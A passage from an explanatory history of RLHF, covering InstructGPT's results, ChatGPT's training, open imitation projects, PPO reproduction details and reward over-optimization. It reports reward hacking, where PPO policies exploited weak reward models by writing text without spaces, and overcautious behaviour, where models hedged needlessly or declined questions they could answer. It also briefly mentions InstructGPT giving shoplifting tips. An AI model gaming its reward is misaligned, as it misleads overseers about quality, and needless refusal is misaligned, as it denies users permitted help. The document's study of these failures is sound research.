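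The recovery was also weaker when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 in this setting, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. The supervised baseline scored 15.8, which suggests that much of the loss comes from imitating the demonstrations and not from reinforcement learning. Some of it may not be a loss of ability, because F1 measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, and a model that replies in full sentences can lose points on a correct answer. Still, OpenAI overstated the result when it wrote in its announcement that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", since the paper reports remaining losses on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

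### What labelers preferred

On customers' requests, labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the supervised baseline, and the PPO models highest. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, and to the supervised baseline 73% of the time. (The last two figures seem out of order, since the supervised baseline was the stronger opponent, but the difference is within the margin of error.) The unscreened labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The ranking also held on prompts that customers had originally written for GPT-3.

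The most widely repeated result is that labelers liked the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, better than those of the largest GPT-3, which is more than 100 times its size. The small model was still less capable in some ways. On DROP with examples in the prompt, for instance, it scored 24 and the large GPT-3 scored 35. The comparison suggests that labelers minded GPT-3's failure to do what people asked more than the small model's lack of ability.

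Labelers also checked for invented facts in closed-domain tasks, such as summaries, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of these answers and GPT-3 in 41%. However, the supervised models did so less often than the PPO models, so reinforcement learning undid part of the improvement on this measure. The evidence that InstructGPT is more truthful in general is even weaker. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the conference version, they changed this to "more often" and thanked two readers for noticing that the automatic scores overstated the gain.

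The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Against the supervised baseline, which was trained on only 13,000 demonstrations, the FLAN version won 30% of comparisons and the T0 version 27%. For customers' requests, a small set of demonstrations written for such requests produced a better model than a collection about 80 times as large of mainly academic tasks.

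All of this took far less compute than pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and training with PPO-ptx took 60. OpenAI suggested that a process with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining has only a limited ability to teach new skills. It said one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. This is plausible, but the argument is indirect, because a small amount of training could in principle teach something new, and none of the paper's experiments tested whether it had.

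### French stories, code and obedience

More than 96% of the training data was in English, and very little of it involved computer code, yet InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code. When Ouyang and colleagues asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 continued with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a short program, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. They took such cases as a sign that their models can "generalize the notion of 'following instructions'".

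If that is right, it matters a great deal, because no company can pay people to demonstrate every possible task. But the paper's evidence for it is thin. The team didn't measure these abilities systematically, and it chose the example prompts to illustrate them, though it didn't select among the outputs. GPT-3 could also answer the question about the program roughly half the time, so the difference is partly in reliability. A small share of the prompts were in languages other than English, at least 20 in all, including French. And when the researchers made a similar request in Swedish, for a story about a frog, InstructGPT understood the request but wrote the story mostly in English.

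Somewhat better evidence comes from an experiment on toxic language. The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sentences, many of them offensive, and measured the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automatic classifier. With no instruction, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models both scored 0.23. When told to be polite and respectful, GPT-3 stayed at 0.23 and InstructGPT fell to 0.20. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, GPT-3 rose to 0.29 and InstructGPT to 0.40. InstructGPT's toxicity therefore depended much more on its instructions. The supervised baseline moved only between 0.20 and 0.26, which might suggest that this responsiveness came from the PPO stage. It's hard to be sure because, judging by labelers' ratings, the baseline's continuations may often have been very short or broken.

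InstructGPT also followed instructions that a later assistant would refuse. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave tips, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Ouyang and colleagues considered this compliance perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. They had prioritized helpfulness in training and left refusals for later.

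### False premises and several constraints at once

InstructGPT also had trouble with some harmless requests. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer but offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It sometimes hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed possibilities ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it.

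Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged because they had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and the reward model had learned to favor such answers too broadly. They attributed the sock answer to a lack of training prompts with false premises. Scale AI's *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (2022), a summary from one of the companies that supplied the labelers, adds that the model was not very good at yes-or-no questions.

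InstructGPT also performed worse when a request contained several constraints, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or asked for a summary with an exact number of sentences. A lack of examples is a less convincing explanation here, because about a quarter of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint. Labelers found that InstructGPT met such constraints more often than GPT-3, but training had improved its ability to recognize a request more than its ability to meet every condition in it. One possible reason is that a ranking reflects the overall quality of an answer. If a labeler prefers a well-written summary of six sentences to a clumsy one of the requested five, the reward model is trained to score the six-sentence summary higher despite the extra sentence.

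### What the gain from PPO can't tell us

The model trained with reinforcement learning had a 73% win rate over the supervised baseline, but the two models also differed in several other ways, and the experiment wasn't designed to measure what reinforcement learning adds to imitation.

The biggest difference between the supervised baseline and the PPO model is the amount of human work behind them. The baseline learned from about 13,000 demonstrations. The PPO model learned from similar demonstrations and also, through the reward model, from rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered 4 to 9 answers and so contained at least 6 pairs, which makes at least about 200,000 comparisons, counting ties. Any reasonable method might have produced a better model with that much additional information.

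The prompts also came from different sources. Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Customers wrote 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for PPO and the test. The PPO model was therefore trained on the same kind of prompt as the test used, while the supervised baseline was trained mostly on labelers' prompts, which had shorter answers. This mismatch probably explains some of the baseline's disadvantage.

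The paper doesn't report two comparisons that would have been fairer. The team could have paid labelers to write more demonstrations for customers' prompts, at the same cost as the rankings. Or it could have fine-tuned a model on the top-ranked answer to each of the 33,000 prompts, which would have used much of the same human feedback without reinforcement learning.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, later played down the importance of RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that "Imitation learning works nearly as well". A reader objected that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and the hugely successful ChatGPT. But that objection compares ChatGPT with a base model and leaves out the supervised fine-tuning in between. Christiano was comparing RLHF with imitation learning, and InstructGPT's results don't settle whether he was right. Researchers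 outside OpenAI could not rerun the experiment with a better baseline because Ouyang and colleagues did not release their code or training data.

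## ChatGPT and its first imitators, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, ten months after it announced InstructGPT, but this time it published no paper. The launch post described the training in two paragraphs and a diagram, and outsiders spent the following months trying to work out the rest. Some compared the related models that OpenAI sold access to, and others built inexpensive imitations.

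### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it was trained with the same methods but slightly different data. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with the option of using model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue format. To collect comparisons for the reward model, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then trained the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

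Training on dialogues teaches a model to interpret each message using the earlier ones, so that it treats "make it shorter" as a request about its previous answer. OpenAI didn't explain why it repeated the process. A likely reason is that new rankings keep the reward model reliable as the policy's behavior changes. Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment had shown that this was needed.

The post gave no test results and left out the number of dialogues and rankings, the number of rounds, the model's size and all the training settings. It identified the starting point only as a model "in the GPT-3.5 series" that had finished training in early 2022. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of ChatGPT's quality came from the dialogues, how much from the extra rounds and how much from a better base model.

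OpenAI was more forthcoming about ChatGPT's faults. It attributed the wordy answers partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also gave several reasons why false statements were hard to fix. One was that the ideal answer in supervised training depends on what the model has learned, but the person writing the demonstration goes by what they know themselves. If a trainer writes down the capital of a small country and the model has never learned it, this trains the model to name a capital whether or not it has learned the right one.

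### The model index

Researchers could pay to query several of ChatGPT's relatives. In late 2022 OpenAI published a "model index for researchers", which sorted these models by training method. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, relied on it to choose six models for testing. The main family looked like this:

| Model | Built on | Training method |
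|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Pretraining only (the original GPT-3) |
| davinci-instruct-beta | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | Not disclosed | Training on text and a large amount of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that human labelers scored 7 out of 7. It uses no reward model or reinforcement learning.

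The index also made the name GPT-3.5 public. Until then, users of text-davinci-002 generally didn't know that it had a different base model from text-davinci-001, so they could easily attribute improvements from pretraining to better instruction tuning.

### Tracing abilities to training stages

*How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, 2022), published eleven days after ChatGPT's launch, tried to trace each of ChatGPT's abilities to a stage of training. It compared each model with its predecessor. If the newer model had an ability that the older one lacked, the training in between was the likely source.

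They credited pretraining with fluent writing, world knowledge and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, since davinci already had all three. They credited instruction tuning with the ability to follow instructions, including those for new tasks, and suspected that the ability to reason in written-out steps came from training on code. They credited RLHF with longer, more balanced answers and refusals of improper questions, because text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT differed in these ways from text-davinci-002, which was tuned with supervised learning.

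Fu and colleagues tended to believe that training on code had taught the models to reason step by step, but they called this a hypothesis and acknowledged that their evidence was a correlation. The original davinci was poor at such reasoning, and text-davinci-001 remained poor at it after instruction tuning, whereas code-davinci-002 was good at it. Such comparisons are fragile because the models can differ in other ways too. Compared with davinci, code-davinci-002 could process much longer texts and had been trained on more recent data, which led Fu and colleagues to guess that it came from a different base model. If so, any other difference between the two base models could also explain the better reasoning.

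They were more confident that instruction tuning and RLHF "unlock" abilities rather than create them, a hypothesis they called so strong "that it is hard not to believe". Their main reason was that post-training is tiny compared with pretraining. OpenAI had given the same reason for InstructGPT, and it was just as indirect here.

A better test is to give the base model examples of a task and see whether it already does as well as the models tuned from it. Ye and colleagues did this for nine types of language task. One was to judge whether laptop reviews were positive or negative about a particular feature. With three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 got 97% right, compared with 85% for text-davinci-002 and 86% for text-davinci-003. The 97% comes from only 100 reviews, but the difference is too large to be chance. For this task, at least, tuning added no new ability. Small cues also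 helped the original davinci. When Ye and colleagues removed the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt, it largely stopped producing usable answers on most of the datasets they checked.

Fu and colleagues called code-davinci-002 the base model of the series, but they thought it very likely that OpenAI had already tuned it on some instructions, which would complicate the comparison. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had done so.

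Their claims about ChatGPT itself were the weakest, because it wasn't yet available to developers and they relied on the impressions of people who had chatted with it. They were most amazed that ChatGPT declined questions outside its knowledge, such as those about events after June 2021, and they credited RLHF with this. But trainers' demonstrations could also have taught the model to decline, and OpenAI reported in its launch post that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. The refusals therefore look more like a general tendency to decline certain kinds of question than reliable knowledge of the model's own limits.

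### How a supervised model became an example of RLHF

For most of 2022, many users of text-davinci-002 believed it was the RLHF model from the InstructGPT paper. This belief affected a debate about "mode collapse", a model's drastic bias toward particular answers or phrases.

The pseudonymous researcher janus (2022) documented the phenomenon in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question, often giving each successive token more than 99% probability. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave much higher probability to certain numbers, often 97. If janus changed the middle of the answer about bugs and let the model continue, the answer usually still ended by leaving it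 up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

Some people suggested that the model was running at a lower temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before the software picks a token. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, as expected for such a confident model. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 1.4 only changes them to about 96% and 4%. At 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense, but it followed the same template until then.

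The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The explanation seemed natural, since reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well rather than for reproducing the variety of human text. Then janus learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). In it, janus described attributing the model's odd behavior to RLHF in conversations with dozens of people over several months, without anyone objecting.

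The correction removed the best-known evidence that RLHF in particular causes mode collapse. It did not rule out RLHF as a cause, partly because FeedME's training data included answers written by other models. Jan Leike, who then co-led alignment research at OpenAI, described those models as "a mix of previously trained models", with very few samples from base models, if any. If some of them were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned the same behavior by imitating their answers.

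A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), tested the actual RLHF model, text-davinci-003, and reported that it did not collapse to 97 on the original prompt. Across four prompts for random numbers, the tuned models' choices were not consistently less varied than the base model's. The post suggested that the KL penalty might protect variety by keeping an RLHF model close to the base model. This is doubtful for a model trained like InstructGPT. InstructGPT's penalty was weak, and it measured drift from the supervised model, so it would not restore variety that supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

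A reader who had generated a lot of poetry with these models disagreed with the post, ranking davinci as the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then text-davinci-003. He pointed out that measuring the variety of single tokens can miss the problem. Paul Christiano had told janus about an OpenAI model, trained too hard to produce positive text, that steered every story toward a wedding party. Such a model might vary its wording while ending every story the same way. The random-number tests could not have detected this, so they show only that RLHF doesn't always produce the specific bias janus found.

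The mistake also affected studies that had used text-davinci-001 or 002 as examples of RLHF. Those models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, so the studies' findings about how well they followed instructions are evidence of what models can learn by imitating good answers.

Ye and colleagues compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They found the two about equal on most of their tasks, with the RLHF model worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same. They concluded that RLHF makes answers more human-like without adding much ability. But most of their tests have a single correct label, so they don't measure most of what labelers reward. OpenAI also trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the training method was probably not the only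 difference.

In 2025 people were still arguing about whether OpenAI had misled them. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* (2025) called it a definitive case of lying. A commenter replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said the models were the same, though it had done little to correct the impression. OpenAI had mentioned the "slightly different" method in a footnote in January 2022 and promised to describe it in a forthcoming publication, but the difference was substantial for readers trying to learn what RLHF does.

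### Four replications by imitation

Researchers outside OpenAI didn't have its labelers or its customers' requests, so the quickest way to replicate ChatGPT was to skip reinforcement learning and collect example answers cheaply. Later projects followed the approach of Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Vicuna and OpenAssistant. The last three built on LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters that Meta released to researchers in February 2023.

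| Project | Base model | Training data | Reported cost | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, 175B | 52,000 instructions and answers written by GPT-3 itself | About $600 for data, $340 for tuning | Close to text-davinci-001 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003 | Under $500 for data, under $100 for tuning | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 |
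| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | About 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared | About $300 for tuning | 92% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as judge |
| OpenAssistant | Pythia 12B, LLaMA 30B | Dialogues from a pool of 161,000 volunteer-written messages | Writers unpaid | Preferred to ChatGPT in 48.3% of comparisons |

Yizhong Wang and colleagues published *Self-Instruct* in December 2022. They wrote 175 example tasks by hand and used the base GPT-3 to generate more. Because a base model tends to continue a list of requests with more requests, they could get new instructions by prompting it with eight existing ones, six written by people and two by the model. They then prompted GPT-3 to write an input and an answer for each new instruction, discarded instructions that were too similar to existing ones, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the result.

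When an expert checked 200 of the examples, only 54% had a valid instruction, a suitable input and a correct answer. Training on the data still raised GPT-3's score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to text-davinci-001's 40.8. The score measures word overlap with a reference answer, and a base model that doesn't answer at all gets close to zero, so much of the gain probably came from recognizing the request. GPT-3 had written all the training answers, so the ability couldn't have come from a stronger model. Of the four projects, this one provides the clearest evidence that instruction tuning can bring out an ability the base model already has, although the 175 human-written tasks also contributed.

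Rohan Taori and colleagues at Stanford released Alpaca in March 2023, using a simplified version of the same procedure with a much more capable model to generate the data. They used text-davinci-003 to produce the instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them in three hours on eight processors. Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and the result was a near tie. This was a weak test, because it had 179 comparisons, used mostly short tasks and relied on the developers' own judgments. The team pointed out that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, for instance that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, and took the public demo offline within days.

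A team based mainly at Berkeley released Vicuna at the end of March. Its training data came from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. These conversations gave the model examples of real requests and exchanges of several turns. The team also raised the maximum length of text the model could process from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. To evaluate Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 score different models' answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The team summarized the result as Vicuna reaching more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

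That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because the untuned LLaMA 13B reached 68% on the same scale and a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca 76%. By GPT-4's ratings, Vicuna had closed about three quarters of the gap between its base model and ChatGPT. A few months later, Lianmin Zheng and others from the same team reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects: 47.0 for LLaMA 13B, 52.1 for Vicuna and 70.0 for GPT-3.5, which means the tuning had closed less than a quarter of the gap on that test.

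OpenAssistant, organized through the open-source group LAION, avoided training on ChatGPT's outputs. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote messages as either the user or the assistant. Conversations branched because several people could reply to the same message, and other volunteers rated and ranked the replies. The collection, which Andreas Köpf and colleagues described in April 2023, has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. The project also trained reward models on the rankings, but supervised fine-tuning produced its best-known chatbots. The first version of the paper reported a preference study in which OpenAssistant's replies nearly matched ChatGPT's. The volunteers were not a representative group. Of those who answered a survey, 89% were male, and the median age was 26.

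All four projects used supervised fine-tuning, but Self-Instruct and OpenAssistant are better evidence than Alpaca and Vicuna of what it can do without RLHF. A base model wrote Self-Instruct's training answers, and people wrote OpenAssistant's. Alpaca was trained on answers from text-davinci-003 and Vicuna on answers from ChatGPT, and OpenAI had trained both of those models with human rankings and PPO.

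### The False Promise study

By May 2023 people often said that small open models had almost caught up with ChatGPT. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's outputs, varying the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of the data was a broad mixture of conversations from ShareGPT, answers from a public question dataset and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord.

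At first, the researchers were surprised by how well the imitation models seemed to follow instructions. In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

They then ran standard tests of knowledge and programming, and most of the improvement disappeared. More imitation data left the scores flat or lowered them, while a larger base model raised them. The clearest result concerns Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. The researchers also made a narrow training set of about 6,000 questions in the same style, with ChatGPT's answers.

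| Base model | No imitation | Broad ChatGPT data | ChatGPT answers to similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on its conversations made both models worse at factual questions, but training the larger one on a much smaller set of relevant answers brought it most of the way to ChatGPT's level. The decline fits OpenAI's remark about demonstrations that go beyond what a model has learned, since a small model that copies ChatGPT's confident answers learns to sound informed on subjects it has learned little about. Some of the decline may also be due to format, as with InstructGPT's scores on DROP.

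The models had learned mostly style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA 13B also gave a list 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, sampled a second time, gave a list 83% of the time. Crowdworkers who don't check the facts will often consider two confident, well-organized answers equally good.

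Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could close the gap only with an enormous amount of data covering everything ChatGPT can do, or with a better base model. They recommended working on base models. The study supports this for knowledge, but the ratings partly reflected a real improvement, because imitation had taught the models to treat a prompt as a request and to answer in a helpful form. This took very little data. GPT-4, used as a second judge, rated the models about as highly after a small amount of imitation as after a large one. *LIMA*, published the same month, pursued this observation with only 1,000 examples.

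### Distillation at a larger scale

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, later became far more successful than the study's title suggests. Within weeks, Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Orca, which was also based on LLaMA 13B. They prompted ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their reasoning, mostly on tasks from the FLAN collection, and trained Orca on about five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7, ChatGPT 48.9 and Vicuna 23.3. On a set of professional and university entrance exams, Orca scored 41.7 and ChatGPT 47.2.

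Orca and Vicuna had the same base model, so the base model had not held Vicuna back on those reasoning tasks. Vicuna had learned from whatever people happened to ask ChatGPT, while Orca's data contained many more reasoning tasks, with the steps written out. Orca's result agrees with the narrow experiment on Natural Questions, where relevant data also worked, and shows that collecting the "enormous" amount of data was less impractical than Gudibande and colleagues had thought.

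Later projects improved the data and the base model together. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written-out solutions from its reasoning model R1. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 55.5% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. This success depended on the base model's extensive pretraining on mathematics, the kind of work the Berkeley group had recommended.

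The amount of data worth collecting depends on the goal. *Lecture 2* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training puts the minimum for supervised fine-tuning in a single domain at 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, but adds that results often keep improving up to millions of prompts. Its example of this larger scale is OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples written by an open model. Distilled data like this is now a standard part of openly documented training pipelines.

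## Reproducing the reinforcement learning stage, 2023 to 2025

Alpaca, Vicuna and most other early imitations of ChatGPT stopped after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had described the remaining steps of InstructGPT's training in detail, but these steps needed far more hardware than imitation and were easy to get subtly wrong. Open-source developers released code for the whole procedure within months of ChatGPT's launch, but it took longer to establish whether that code worked the same way as OpenAI's and whether a rising reward meant better answers.

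### Why most replications stopped at imitation

Supervised fine-tuning involves one model, while PPO, as OpenAI used it, involves four: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model for computing the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. At two bytes per parameter, four models of 7 billion parameters each take up 56 gigabytes, not counting the extra memory for training. The policy also has to generate new answers throughout training. According to *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), this can take up to ten times as long as computing an update.

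PPO also has more than a dozen settings, and results depend heavily on some of them. Havrilla and colleagues needed batches of at least 128 answers and a learning rate about a tenth of the one for supervised fine-tuning. When they trained for too long or with too weak a KL penalty, the model overfitted to the reward model. Mistakes are hard to notice because faulty PPO code often keeps running, and the reward may rise while the answers get worse.

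trlX, from the open-source group CarperAI, was one of the first libraries to make this kind of training practical for outsiders. It saves memory by freezing the policy's lower layers. The frozen layers stay identical to those of the starting model, so the software can store them once and use them for both. With this and other savings, trlX cut the memory overhead for a 6-billion-parameter model by up to 75%. Havrilla and colleagues used it to train models of 160 million to 20 billion parameters on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful dialogue. At every size, people preferred the PPO model to the supervised model it started from in at least 60% of comparisons.

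They also ran PPO directly on base models, without supervised fine-tuning first. This worked only for their two largest models, but it helps show which training stage causes the "alignment tax" that OpenAI had reported. On TriviaQA, the 6.9-billion-parameter base model scored 15.1%. Supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 2.7%, and adding PPO left it at 3.0%. The model trained with PPO alone scored 14.9%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused nearly all of the loss in this experiment, though some of the loss may again reflect how the answers were worded.

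ColossalChat, built on LLaMA, appeared in March 2023. Synced's *ColossalChat* (2023), an announcement written by the developers, called it the first practical open project with a complete RLHF process. The code covered all three of InstructGPT's stages, including the pretraining term, and came with about 100,000 questions and answers in English and Chinese. The developers conceded that limited computing power and data held the model back in some situations. They claimed results comparable to ChatGPT's but offered only sample answers as evidence, so the release did not show that the full procedure improved on imitation.

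### Matching OpenAI's 2019 code

Comparing a reimplementation with the original while both are training is a good way to check whether it is correct. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post by Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, describes how they did this for the code behind Ziegler and colleagues' experiments with happy and descriptive text.

OpenAI's original code was difficult even to run because it depended on an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow and worked only on one configuration of eight processors, which only Amazon rented out. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar text. The team's new version, written in the more modern library PyTorch, produced learning curves nearly identical to OpenAI's.

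The most surprising obstacle was a difference between the TensorFlow and PyTorch versions of Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, $\sqrt{v_t}$, plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. This constant is $\varepsilon$ in TensorFlow but effectively $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ in PyTorch, where $t$ is the number of updates so far. With the usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, PyTorch's constant is about 30 times smaller at the first update, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives larger early updates in PyTorch.

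This mattered because PPO works best with small changes to the policy. Early in training, the largest increase in any token's probability was a factor of 1.23 with OpenAI's code and 1.81 with PyTorch's Adam. With PyTorch's Adam, PPO's clipping also took effect 4.4 times as often, and the estimated KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved, was about six times as large. When the team rewrote Adam in TensorFlow's style, the factor fell to 1.25. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version, but the largest became less stable with PyTorch's, a problem that copying every setting from OpenAI's paper might not have prevented.

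The team did not reproduce Ziegler and colleagues' summarization results. One run cost nearly $3,000, since it took almost four days on a machine priced at $31 an hour. The reward went up, but the model did not become the "smart copier" that OpenAI had described.

### Rebuilding the summarization experiments

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) returned to summarization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Stiennon and colleagues' later dataset of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open base models. They used 116,722 human-written summaries for supervised fine-tuning and 92,858 comparisons for the reward model. PPO training then used a million generated summaries. To make the result easy to repeat, they used the same learning rate in every stage and ran every experiment with four random seeds.

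They list 25 implementation details. Several explain why PPO code can look correct and still fail.

A model learns when to stop because each training summary ends with an end-of-text token. The training software also adds padding tokens to make the texts in a batch equally long, then ignores them. Many developers use the end-of-text token as padding, so the software ignores the real end-of-text tokens too, and the model often fails to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by giving padding its own token.

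Their reward model can produce a number after every token, but training adjusts only the number at the end-of-text token. The others are meaningless and almost always negative. A summary that reaches the length limit without producing that token has no valid score, so the researchers assigned it a fixed reward of −1. This also teaches the summarizing model to finish within the limit.

**Reward normalization.** The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, which causes trouble when unfinished summaries receive a fixed reward of −1. If ordinary summaries scored around −5, the model would gain by never finishing. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, an early guide to using trlX on the same data, instead subtracts the score of the human-written summary of the same post. The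 scale of the scores also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.

If the value function starts with random predictions, the first updates push the policy in poor directions. Huang and colleagues started it as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to recognize good summaries. OpenAI's 2019 code set its initial predictions to zero, and the trlX guide started it from the supervised model.

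Developers often use dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to prevent overfitting. With dropout on, an unchanged model can give the same token two different probabilities, which distorts PPO's comparison of new and old probabilities. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

The list documents one system that worked, but it doesn't show how much most of the items contribute. The team tested only one PPO detail with and without the change, an optional rescaling of the rewards within each batch.

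With GPT-3.5 as judge, the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. Both new models are larger than OpenAI's, so beating it was not in itself a great achievement. A stronger sign that the reproduction worked is that performance improved with model size in all three stages, as in OpenAI's experiments.

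Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their total reward was higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to write without spaces, in strings beginning "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, worse than chance, and in these two runs PPO had moved the policy a long way toward text that such a model scored highly.

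### When the reward rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2020. They trained summarizers with progressively weaker KL penalties and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. At first the labelers' approval rose along with the reward model's predictions. With more optimization, the predictions kept rising while approval fell, until the summaries the reward model rated highest were among the worst. This is called reward over-optimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

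Tracing such curves with people is expensive because each point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They treated this model as the "gold" standard of quality and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

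The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the curve for reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

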